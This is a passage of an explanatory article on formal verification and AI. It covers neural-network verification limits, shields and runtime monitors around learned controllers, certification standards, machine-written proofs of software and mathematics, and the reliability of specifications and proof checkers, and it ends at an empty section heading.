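The 94 percent can't be generalized to all neural networks, because participants proposed the problems and some were easy. A deliberately simple baseline tool solved 46 percent. Other sets are harder by design. The vision transformer set, for example, leaves out questions that a basic method could already settle. To build another set, which mixes easy and hard questions, one of the organizers first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about whether a tiny change to an image could change its label. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN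 failed to settle 5 percent of them overall and 14 percent of those for the hardest network.

Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. One of the six image classifiers behind those questions, trained to permit proofs, labelled 84 percent of test images correctly. For 66 percent of the images, there was a proof that small changes would not alter the correct label. When the permitted changes were four times as large, the figures for the same architecture fell to 57 and 35 percent.

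The verifiers can be wrong too. The contest recorded 94 results from fourth-placed NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. It recorded none from Vibecheck, but the right answer is usually unknown, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to supply a proof that an independent program can check, as Lean checks mathematical proofs.

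The sizes of the contest's networks show how far they are from language models:

| Network | Parameters | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Does the class stay the same near a given sentence? |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Is the advice right throughout a region? |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Can a tiny change to the image alter the label? |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Can changing one or more pixels alter the label? |
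| Kimi K2, a language model | about 1 trillion | — |

The comparison with VGGNet16 understates the gap, because some of its 18 problems change only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The vision transformers are a better comparison because language models use the same basic architecture. Kimi K2 is about 13 million times as large as the biggest of these vision transformers. The developers kept the transformers to two or three layers and three attention heads to make verification possible, and the transformers label only about 60 percent of test images correctly.

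### Safe angles and safe sentences

More computing power alone would not close this gap. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the text. A verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all, so a practical proof has to cover a set of texts that can be described simply, such as those that fit a given pattern. Limiting how much small changes in the input can change the output would make bounds easier to compute, but it would also prevent the sharp shifts of attention that a model needs to follow an exact procedure.

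Defining Y is even harder. In ACAS Xu, "do not advise clear of conflict" is a comparison between five numbers, and a rule that a turn must not exceed 3 degrees per second is a single inequality. No such formula separates safe sentences from dangerous ones. "Take two tablets now" may be right for one patient and fatal for another. Even with a verifier fast enough for a trillion parameters, someone would have to specify which texts it should prove the model cannot produce.

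One of the contest's benchmarks, safeNLP, shows how much researchers have to narrow the question. It contains two small classifiers, one for recognizing when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and one for medical queries. The developers took sentences from each dataset and generated variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. An existing language model turned each variant into 30 numbers, and the developers found the smallest box containing the results. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in that box.

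Such a proof covers the 4,000-parameter classifier but not the much larger model that produces the 30 numbers. The proof does not apply if a patient phrases the question in a way that falls outside the box. The box may also contain points that correspond to sentences with a different meaning. A verified classifier could still be a useful filter in front of a chatbot, as its developers suggest, but it gives no guarantee about the chatbot's reply.

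### Leaving the network unproved

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues therefore advise engineers not to make a large model the trusted part of a machine. Their agenda instead applies proofs to smaller components that limit what the model can do.

Shields are one such component. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018) how to build one automatically from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of how the system can change, both supplied by the designer. Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators such as G for "always" and X for "at the next step". The rule "the tank never overflows" becomes G(level ≤ 100).

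The software then treats safety as a game against the worst possible behaviour of the environment. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the environment can force the system into a marked one whatever the controller does. It repeats the second step until it finds no new states to mark. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in unmarked states.

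Suppose a tank holds 100 litres, an open valve adds up to 2 litres per second, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. If the valve opens at 95 litres, the tank will hold at most 97 litres a second later, but the level could reach 101 before the valve can close. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve at any level above 94 litres. The controller can be a network of any size, because the shield doesn't use its parameters. The calculation can still become too large if the model of the environment has many variables, since each one multiplies the number of states.

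A shield normally replaces one action and then lets the network continue. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), hands over control entirely. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler backup based on the older 747's. In the version Zheng and colleagues propose, the backup might make a drone hover or a car brake. The backup can be much less capable than the network, as long as it is safe.

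### An emergency brake, step by step

Suppose a large network controls a car's steering, speed and brakes. All the backup controller can do is brake fully until the car stops. Every 0.1 seconds, the monitor must decide whether the network may stay in control until the next check.

Let v be the car's speed and b the deceleration under full braking. Let a be the highest acceleration the network can command, and t the longest time from a check that the car passes until the brakes take hold after the next one. Let e be the largest error in the measured distance to an obstacle. The monitor leaves the network in control only if the measured distance is at least

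D = v × t + a × t²/2 + (v + a × t)²/(2b) + e

The first two terms are the distance the car covers if the network accelerates as hard as it can before the brakes respond. The third is the braking distance from the resulting speed.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond, so t is 0.4 seconds. With a = 3 and b = 6 metres per second squared and e = 2 metres, the car could cover 8.2 metres before braking and 37.5 metres while braking. D is therefore about 47.7 metres.

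The proof is by induction. If the car passes a check, it can stop in time even if the network does the worst thing possible before the next check. At that check, either the car passes again or the backup applies the brakes, and the formula includes enough room for the car to stop. As with the pump, the proof holds regardless of how the network works.

It does require several assumptions:

- The sensors detect the obstacle before it is closer than D, and their distance error is never more than 2 metres.
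- The measured speed is correct, or at least not too low.
- The obstacle does not move towards the car.
- The road and tyres allow a deceleration of at least 6 metres per second squared.
- The monitor and the backup run on time, and the brakes obey them.

If rain reduces the possible deceleration to 4 m/s², a car that starts braking at the last permitted moment will hit the obstacle at about 12 metres per second, or 44 km/h, even though the monitor worked as specified. This is a simple case of the world-model objection. The designer could always assume a deceleration of 4 m/s², but D would then be about 66 metres, and on a dry road the car would brake almost 19 metres earlier than necessary. Unnecessary emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision, which this specification does not cover.

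The first assumption is the most troublesome because the detector is usually a neural network. If it mistakes a white lorry for sky, the monitor receives no distance to check. Radar measures distance directly and can reduce this risk, but it also has blind spots. Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report "unknown" when they cannot interpret their input, so that the monitor can slow the car down. Engineers would set the threshold for reporting "unknown" by testing, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge provides evidence but not a formal guarantee.

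A proof can sometimes include a small controller. Zheng and colleagues cite research that verified a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the car. The method, reachability analysis, calculates a region containing every speed and distance the car could reach from a given set of starting points, then checks that the region includes no collisions. It can show that the network brakes well enough without a backup, but it depends on the same kinds of assumptions about sensors and roads.

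### Checking plans written by a language model

Language models in robots usually write a plan, often as a short program, which conventional software carries out. A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system with finitely many states, can check such a plan before the robot moves.

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *RepV*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini write Python programs for a simulated car from ready-made commands such as "stop" and "pedestrian observed". Each program became a small diagram of states and transitions. The rule "yield to pedestrians" became

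G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity)

which means that whenever the car observes a pedestrian, it must send no movement command at the next step. The model checker needed less than 0.1 seconds per plan.

Someone has to write each formula by hand, and RepV is designed to avoid this for new rules. A second language model, o1-mini, reads the plan and a rule in ordinary English, judges whether the plan complies and gives a reason. A small network then predicts whether the model checker would agree. If it predicts disagreement, RepV reverses the judgment. The small network has 197,000 parameters and was trained on 400 plans that the model checker had labelled using 15 rules.

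RepV matched the model checker at least 95 percent of the time for the simulated car and a similar wheeled robot. For a legged indoor robot and a drone, which it had not seen in training, the rate was at least 90 percent. In one case, o1-mini wrongly classified a plan as breaking the rule "always avoiding pedestrians". RepV estimated a 97.1 percent chance that the plan complied, and the model checker confirmed that it did.

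Some of RepV's terms overstate what they describe. Yang and colleagues call a plan "safe" if o1-mini and the model checker agree about it, even when they agree that it breaks the rule. The "probabilistic guarantee" is an estimate calibrated on 400 more plans, and it assumes that new plans come from the same distribution. An error rate of 5 to 10 percent is also far too high for RepV to be the only safeguard on a car.

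Once a formula exists, the model checker is the better choice because it gives an exact answer for the plan's diagram and is much faster than RepV, which takes about 2.5 seconds. RepV is more useful for selecting training data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the planner on 150 plans that RepV had rated very likely to comply. The planner then followed the rules 10 to 20 percent more often than planners trained by the other methods in the comparison, one of which used 400 unfiltered plans.

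A plan that passes the model checker can still cause an accident. The pedestrian rule doesn't specify how quickly the car must stop, and it has no effect if the camera misses the pedestrian. Plans from a symbolic planner like the one in the Tufts robot experiment are likewise valid only if the planner's model of the world is correct. A limit on actions is easier to enforce while the machine is running. Yang and colleagues used a rule that the drone must stay below 10 metres and land at no more than 1 metre per second. A shield could enforce both limits directly, whatever the plan contains.

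### What the October 2026 agenda adds

Most of the methods Zheng and colleagues recommend are years old. Their contribution is to describe how to combine them in a machine that contains a large language or vision model. The model would help interpret scenes, draft specifications and propose plans, and separate tools would check each result where an exact check exists. Every connection between components would have a written contract covering units, coordinates, uncertainty and how long a measurement stays valid.

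This could make updates easier, because engineers may not have to verify the whole vehicle again if a new vision model satisfies the same contract as the old one. However, a vision model's contract will often be statistical, such as a guarantee that its position error stays below half a metre in 99 percent of cases. Zheng and colleagues insist that any claim about the complete system must include such conditions.

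Language models could also help with testing. The agenda describes TARGET, which translates traffic laws into a restricted formal language and generates driving scenarios from the result, and SAFE, which reconstructs crashes from accident reports. Both use the model to read documents, but not to decide whether a car has passed the test.

The agenda comes from 14 researchers, 13 of them at universities and one at a company that develops self-driving software. It includes no data on whether machines built this way have fewer accidents. It also says that some important properties cannot be monitored during operation, because they depend on future events or on physical conditions that no sensor measures.

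### What certification bodies accept

Aviation authorities already accept formal proofs for conventional software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, allows developers to replace some tests with proofs. But the main standard expects developers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, which nobody can do for the parameters of a trained network.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist a human or work with one, and requires the network to stop learning before approval. Evidence of robustness can include formal methods, testing and careful control of the training data. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year also treats systems that have finished learning separately from those that keep learning in service. Neither document provides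 a route to approval for a language model that flies an aircraft without human supervision.

The aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, which studied formal methods with EASA in 2023, contributed a realistic benchmark to the verification contest. Its networks have up to 262,000 parameters and estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. They mainly help to schedule maintenance, a more modest use than flying the aircraft. One rule requires the estimate to move in the expected direction when a measurement changes. In its description of the benchmark, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, the company calls checks of correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions.

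ASTM F3269, an industry standard revised in 2021, covers designs like Simplex. It describes how a trusted component can limit the behaviour of a complex one in an aircraft. The ACAS Xu standard published in 2020 kept the lookup tables. The following year, researchers from Airbus and French institutes proposed a compromise in which networks replace most of the table and the original entries remain as a safety net.

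Car regulators rely more on tests and audits. United Nations Regulation 157, which has applied to automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, combines test drives with an inspection of the manufacturer's safety procedures. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in cars, recommends formal verification for functions in the two highest risk classes but does not require it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for components that use AI. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the 2024 federal rule on automatic emergency braking specifies how the system must perform on a test track. None of these rules requires a proof that a driving network is safe.

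### The reply from end-to-end driving

Some developers want a single network to convert camera images directly into driving commands. Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia made the classic case for this in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), arguing that people choose intermediate steps such as lane detection because these are easy to understand, which does not guarantee the best driving. Their network learned to steer from recordings of human drivers, and it steered about 98 percent of the time on a typical test route. In 2024 Tesla announced that one network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving in cities.

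The argument has force because a list of detected objects omits much. A ball rolling into the road suggests that a child may follow. A network trained on video can learn to slow down for the ball, while the braking monitor detects no obstacle in the car's path. The monitor's designers could add a rule about balls, but they could never list every such clue.

Nvidia's network also shows that size is not the only obstacle to verification. It had only about 250,000 parameters, fewer than many networks in the 2026 contest. A verifier might prove that the network's steering hardly changes when the brightness of each pixel changes slightly. But nobody can write a formula for all the images in which the car should turn left.

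Supporters of end-to-end driving would instead rely on driving records. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. That seemed impractical for test fleets then, but large commercial fleets can now drive that far. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, reported in 2025 that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles with about 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, although the number of such crashes was small.

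This is better evidence of safety on real roads than any proof about a braking formula. It is weaker evidence that end-to-end networks are safe, because Waymo says a separate onboard layer checks the paths its networks generate. Miles driven with a human ready to take over are weaker evidence still, because they do not show what the car would have done alone. The method is even less suitable for aircraft, whose required failure rates are too low to establish by testing.

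A car driven by an end-to-end network can still have an emergency-braking monitor. The monitor needs only a speed, a distance and control of the brakes, not a list of objects from the network. The network can respond to a rolling ball, while the monitor brakes for obstacles the network misses. The main drawback is false alarms, and road tests can measure how often they occur.

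## What do machine-written proofs of software show?

The monitors, shields and order forms that restrain a neural network are programs, and a bug in one of them can undo its guarantee. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of bugs, but it used to be too expensive for most software. seL4, the operating-system core that withstood DARPA's testers, has about 8,700 lines of C and a proof that the code does exactly what its specification says. That proof took years of expert work (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). Language models can now write proofs like this. They have also become good at finding bugs just by reading code, so better models might make formal verification either cheap or unnecessary.

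### A proof, an error message and another attempt

Suppose an infusion pump receives messages whose first byte gives a length n, and its software copies the next n bytes into a 64-byte area of memory. The specification requires that the program never write past the end of that area. Because the program copies in a loop, the proof needs an invariant, a statement that holds before every pass through the loop. One sufficient invariant is i ≤ n ≤ 64, where i is the number of bytes copied so far.

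A language model writes a proof, and the proof assistant checks it step by step until it reaches the claim n ≤ 64, which it cannot verify. It stops and prints the claim along with the facts established so far. Those facts are not enough because n is stored in a byte, which can hold any number up to 255. The model reads the error message and searches the program for a reason why n cannot exceed 64. If an earlier line rejects longer messages, the model cites that line and the proof assistant accepts the next attempt. If there is no such line, no proof exists and the model has found a bug, since a message with n = 65 will overwrite whatever lies next in memory.

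Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024) describes an early version of this loop. Emily First, Yuriy Brun and colleagues trained a model, Baldur, to write whole proofs for Isabelle, another proof assistant, and to use Isabelle's error messages to try again when a proof failed. Together with an older tool, Baldur proved nearly 66 percent of the test theorems. Later, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert as "project manager".

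The author of a proof can be unreliable as long as the checker is sound. If only 1 in 100 of a model's attempts is right, a sound checker rejects the other 99, so the mistakes waste time but never end up in an accepted proof. If the checker is instead a neural judge that wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 bad attempts, about 9 percent of the proofs it accepts will be wrong. On a harder problem, where only 1 attempt in 10,000 is right, the share rises to 91 percent. When a model keeps trying until a fallible judge accepts a proof, the accepted proofs are therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, a weakness that a sound checker doesn't have.

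### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), published with Theorem, a verification company, describes the largest test of this approach on everyday software. The work started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to the library.

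Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications of the following form:

for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, which is a check that programmers write into the code. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries. No fuzzer could have tested every possible input under 64 MB, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

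The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point. People have to read only the specification and the description of the machine.

The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions a processor carries out, so a compiler error can't invalidate them. The instructions are for RISC-V, an open processor design. EconoTimes lists the other conditions: each program runs as a single thread, includes all its library code in one file, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a mathematical model of Linux.

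RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the project found hundreds of hidden bugs. In one decompression program, a counter could drop below its minimum and make the program write outside its memory. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination that an ordinary fuzzer would rarely try. The project also found a flaw in libexpat, a widely used program for reading XML files, and a logic error that let a caller bypass a restriction on loading files. Claude repaired the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs, but those proofs help users only after they install the repaired versions.

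The specification is also weak. A decompressor that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, so it would pass. The proofs are good evidence about most servers and phones but do not formally cover them, because these machines have x86 or ARM processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions, and many of their programs run several threads at once. The figure of 239 is not a success rate, since there were also targets that Claude could not prove. Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in the result, but it is publishing many of the proofs and has invited others to check them.

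Proofs also have to be maintained as software changes, and Tweag (2026) counts this upkeep among their biggest burdens, because a small change to one data type can affect many proofs. Proofs about compiled code may be even more fragile, since a new compiler version can change the instructions even when the source code stays the same. A model that can write the proofs in weeks can probably also repair them, but a single round of proofs doesn't test this.

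### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis

Mathematicians have taken the same loop further. In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, after a reviewer found a gap in his first version that took a year to repair. Dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified form of his argument into Lean in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

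The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after a research group at Columbia University gave them a shared graph showing which theorems depended on which others, so that each agent could see what to prove next. That graph is an explicit symbolic structure, much like the records that helped models through long puzzles. People only occasionally told the agents which part of the proof to work on.

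A proof this long could contain an unnoticed extra assumption or a subtly altered theorem, so Anthropic checked for both. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem matches the version already in Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a community project to formalize the same theorem, reviewed the proof and called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement".

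The Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was a harder test of trust than Wiles's argument, which was already known to be right. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. He admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof within about a day. Reviewing a conventional proof of that importance would have taken months or years.

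A proof can be certified without anyone understanding it. In ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the mathematician Daniel Litt calls the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "exceedingly likely to be correct" but adds that no human understands it yet. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that he didn't understand it either, though he noted that the computer checks proofs far more strictly than he does. Mathematicians want to understand a proof because its ideas lead to further results. But a hospital needs to know only that its pump software cannot overwrite its memory, so an unreadable proof would be enough.

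In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Readers can rely on the formalized results now but have to wait for experts to judge the others.

### Code review against symbolic tools

A neural model may not need any formal tools to find bugs. The best evidence is a December 2026 study by Anthropic, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The study concerned logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule about what it should do, often without crashing. The researchers collected 21 known bugs from four projects, including the database SQLite and the compression program zstd, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each bug was fixed. They counted a bug as found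 if the model supplied an input on which the fixed and unfixed programs gave different results.

The researchers compared four methods. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms suspicions and tests them. In an informal correctness proof, it argues in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, which can reveal where the argument fails. The third method was fuzzing with the model's help. The fourth, symbolic execution, runs the program on symbols instead of particular values, and a solver works out which inputs would lead to each outcome. Each method had three attempts per bug. In half of the trials, the researchers told the model which rule the code broke.

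| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The two methods that depended on the model's own reasoning did far better than the two that relied on conventional tools. Newer models also did better. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The benchmark runs also found 316 other bugs in the old versions, and a separate round of tests found previously unknown flaws in macOS, the Rust compiler and other important software. Advocates of scaling can fairly claim these results as a success.

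Some of the improvement may come from memorization. The newest models, when asked about the bugs without seeing any code, recalled 8 to 10 of the 10 that had become public by the end of 2024. Mythos 5.2 found 5 of the 9 bugs that no model recognized and 10 of the other 12. These numbers are small, but Sonnet 4.5 found none of the 9 and Opus 4.5 found only 1, so the newer models are better at finding bugs they haven't memorized.

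The study compared code review with symbolic execution and informal proofs, not with proofs checked by Lean or Rocq. Symbolic execution tends to get stuck in large programs because every "if" can double the number of paths. The informal proofs had no checker, but they went from finding 8 bugs to finding all 21 once a person supplied the rule, which is most of a specification. The model's main difficulty was therefore working out what the code was supposed to do, which better proof tools would not have solved.

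### Why a clean review proves little

In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits argues against securing software by having one probabilistic system check another's work, because this leaves a long tail of bugs that a more persistent attacker can find. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1969 that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. The exception is a program with so few inputs that someone can try them all.

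The 21-bug study shows roughly how much a clean review should reassure an engineer. Mythos 5 finds a logic bug of this kind about 52 percent of the time. If an engineer thinks there is an even chance that a program contains one such bug, a clean review from Mythos 5 lowers that chance only from 50 to 32 percent. A clean review from Mythos 5.2 lowers it to 22 percent. These reductions are useful, but an attacker can run next year's model on the same code and may find a bug the review missed. A proof that the program obeys a rule will still hold then, provided its assumptions do.

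In *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, Livshits accepts that theorem proving offers nearly absolute certainty but points out that running a program is much easier and cheaper for very large systems. Livshits also warns that agents reasoning over millions of lines of code use too many tokens to be affordable, and favours designs such as CODE-AUGUR, from the National University of Singapore, in which a model writes short invariants into the source code and the program checks them as it runs. This approach suits most software well. The work on 123 libraries weakens the argument about cost for small components, which a safety case most depends on, but it doesn't show that anyone can afford to prove a million-line hospital system correct.

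Trying to write a proof can also reveal bugs early. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, found a design error while trying to prove in Rocq that accounts could always cover their fees, before anyone had written the program. By the company's own account, its proofs can find bugs that frontier models miss.

### Specifications that describe the wrong program

A machine-checked proof shows that a formal model of a program meets a specification, but either the model or the specification can be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, think that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. Before the prover can start on a queue shared by several threads, for example, someone must decide whether items have to leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which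 operations other threads can interrupt.

The SysMoBench benchmark tests whether language models can describe real systems in TLA+, a formal language for programs with many interacting parts. Descriptions by frontier models scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for conformance to the actual code. The benchmark's developers asked Claude to describe etcd, a data store that uses a method called Raft to keep its servers in agreement. Claude's description passed every formal check but had little to do with etcd, because it essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper.

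Another description was of ZooKeeper, which also coordinates servers. In the real program, a server's new vote replaces its old one. The model's version kept all votes in a set, so a server's outdated vote for one candidate could remain beside its new vote for another. A proof about this version might reveal a fault that ZooKeeper doesn't have or miss one that it does.

Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs, and others rejected correct ones. For a function that calculates a dose from body weight, these faults could mean leaving out the requirement that weight be above zero, accepting a dose ten times too high, or rejecting the right dose for a child. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.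 The translators in FaithformBench that silently corrected errors had the same weakness.

Engineers can avoid some of these errors by using conventional software, which follows fixed rules, to translate the program into its formal model. They can then correct a mistake in one of those rules for every program at once. They can also run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. Category Labs went further and proved that the C++ function for its balance checks was equivalent to the model it had verified. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided the problem by working on the compiled program itself and taking their specifications from existing tests. Relying on those tests limited them to asking whether programs crash, because the tests covered little else.

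No conversion tool can determine what a program should do. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, contrasts mathematics, whose rules people settled centuries ago, with software, where someone must first write down the intended behaviour and designers cannot foresee everything users will do. Still, a few start-ups are betting that models can verify ordinary software in hours or days.

### A buffer overflow underneath a verified program

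A proof also relies on a trusted base, the software and hardware that it assumes to be correct. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested this with lean-zip, a version of the compression program zlib that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems covers all data under 1 gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This theorem would also hold for a program that copied the data unchanged when compressing and decompressing, so lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format. The theorem also doesn't cover a file that an attacker has written by hand, which need not have come from the compressor.

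Kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation from the program so that Claude would not know it was verified, then had Claude attack it with fuzzers. After about 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. A 64-bit computer counts only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 before starting again at zero, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserves only 23. The program can then write far more data than fits in that space. A malicious 156-byte file was enough to cause the error.

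Claude also crashed the program with a small file whose stated data size was several exabytes. The code that reads this size had no proofs. Both faults lay outside what the agents had verified, and the proofs were right about everything they covered. This is strong evidence for verification, though an attacker can still exploit the unverified parts of a program. Verifying compiled code would help, because a proof about a complete compiled file also covers any runtime inside it. The trusted base would then consist mainly of the proof assistant, the processor and the operating system.

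The proof assistant can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few nonsensical lines that Lean appeared to accept. The security company had found a text operation whose logical definition in Lean gave an empty result, while its compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two "proves" that an empty text is not empty, and Fermat's theorem follows from that contradiction. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

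The trick needed an option that tells Lean to trust compiled code. This option appears as an additional axiom when a user asks what the proof depends on, so anyone who ran that check, as Anthropic did for its own proof, would have spotted it. The trick did not exploit an error in Lean's kernel, which would be more serious. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a kernel error from the summer of 2026 that briefly allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem, but gives no details.

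The checks on the Riemann proof show how to guard against such errors. The Lean and Mathlib communities exported the proof to a plain file, so that no hidden code in the original could interfere, and then ran it through several independently written checkers. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. ENTER.CO reports that someone also rebuilt the proof on an isolated computer and got an identical file of more than 61 billion bytes. A company could apply the same procedure to proofs about pump software at little extra cost, because it requires computing time but hardly any expert labour.

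Checking the connection between the theorem and the running program takes more work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the trusted definitions was harder than getting the proofs. Anthropic had a similar problem with FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the company won't promise that its paper, Lean proofs and running code describe the same system. People have to compare them by hand. Developers can also disagree about what counts as verified. Cryspen wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified parts of its cryptographic code, and Symbolic Software (2026) replied that it had found three. The two companies were already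 in a bitter dispute, so an independent review would be more reliable than either company's claim.

### A trial on two hundred libraries

Researchers could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning 200 similar libraries to two groups. The best available model would review and fuzz the code in one group, and use the same amount of computation to write specifications and proofs for the other. The maintainers would fix every bug that either method found. For the next year, independent teams with newer models would attack all 200 libraries on ordinary computers, without knowing which group each library was in.

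They should separately record bugs that break a proved rule, bugs caused by a false assumption, and bugs that break a rule nobody wrote down. If the attackers found 40 memory errors in the reviewed libraries and 2 in the proved ones, formal verification would clearly be worth doing for this kind of bug. If they found 40 in each group, because real machines differ too much from the modelled ones, the proofs would have added little. If they found none in either group, review would be good enough for most purposes. However, even if 100 libraries had no bugs, 3 percent of all such libraries could still have them, which is too many for a pump.

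Logic bugs need another test because they depend on the specification. Programmers could hide 100 of them in the code and have a model write specifications from the documentation alone. The share of hidden bugs that violate one of those specifications would show how much of the programmers' intent the model had captured. If successive models raised that share from 50 to 99 percent, people would have much less of the specification left to write.

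The trial should also follow the libraries through a year of normal updates and count the hours people spend repairing proofs. A company that updates its software every week cannot use a proof that takes an expert a month to repair.

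## What logical checking adds in medicine and finance

Dosing limits, treatment guidelines, tax forms and benefit rules already specify most of what a program should do in much of medicine and finance, and a conventional program can apply them exactly. But a strong language model can also read and apply them, so it isn't obvious how much a separate rule program adds.

A system can get a case wrong by extracting the wrong facts from the record, such as a kidney value of 72 instead of 27, or by applying the rule wrongly to the right facts. Let e be the share of cases with an extraction error, and i the share of correctly read cases with an inference error. The total error rate is at most

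e + (1 − e) × i

A program that carries out the correct rule eliminates errors in applying the rule but not errors in reading the record. If a model misreads 2 percent of records and misapplies the rule in 3 percent of the rest, the program lowers the error rate from about 4.9 to 2 percent. If a better model misreads 1 percent and misapplies the rule in 0.1 percent of the rest, the program lowers the rate only from about 1.1 to 1 percent. As models get better at applying rules, the case for a rule program depends less on accuracy and more on whether people can inspect and repeat its decisions.

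### Treatment guidelines as programs

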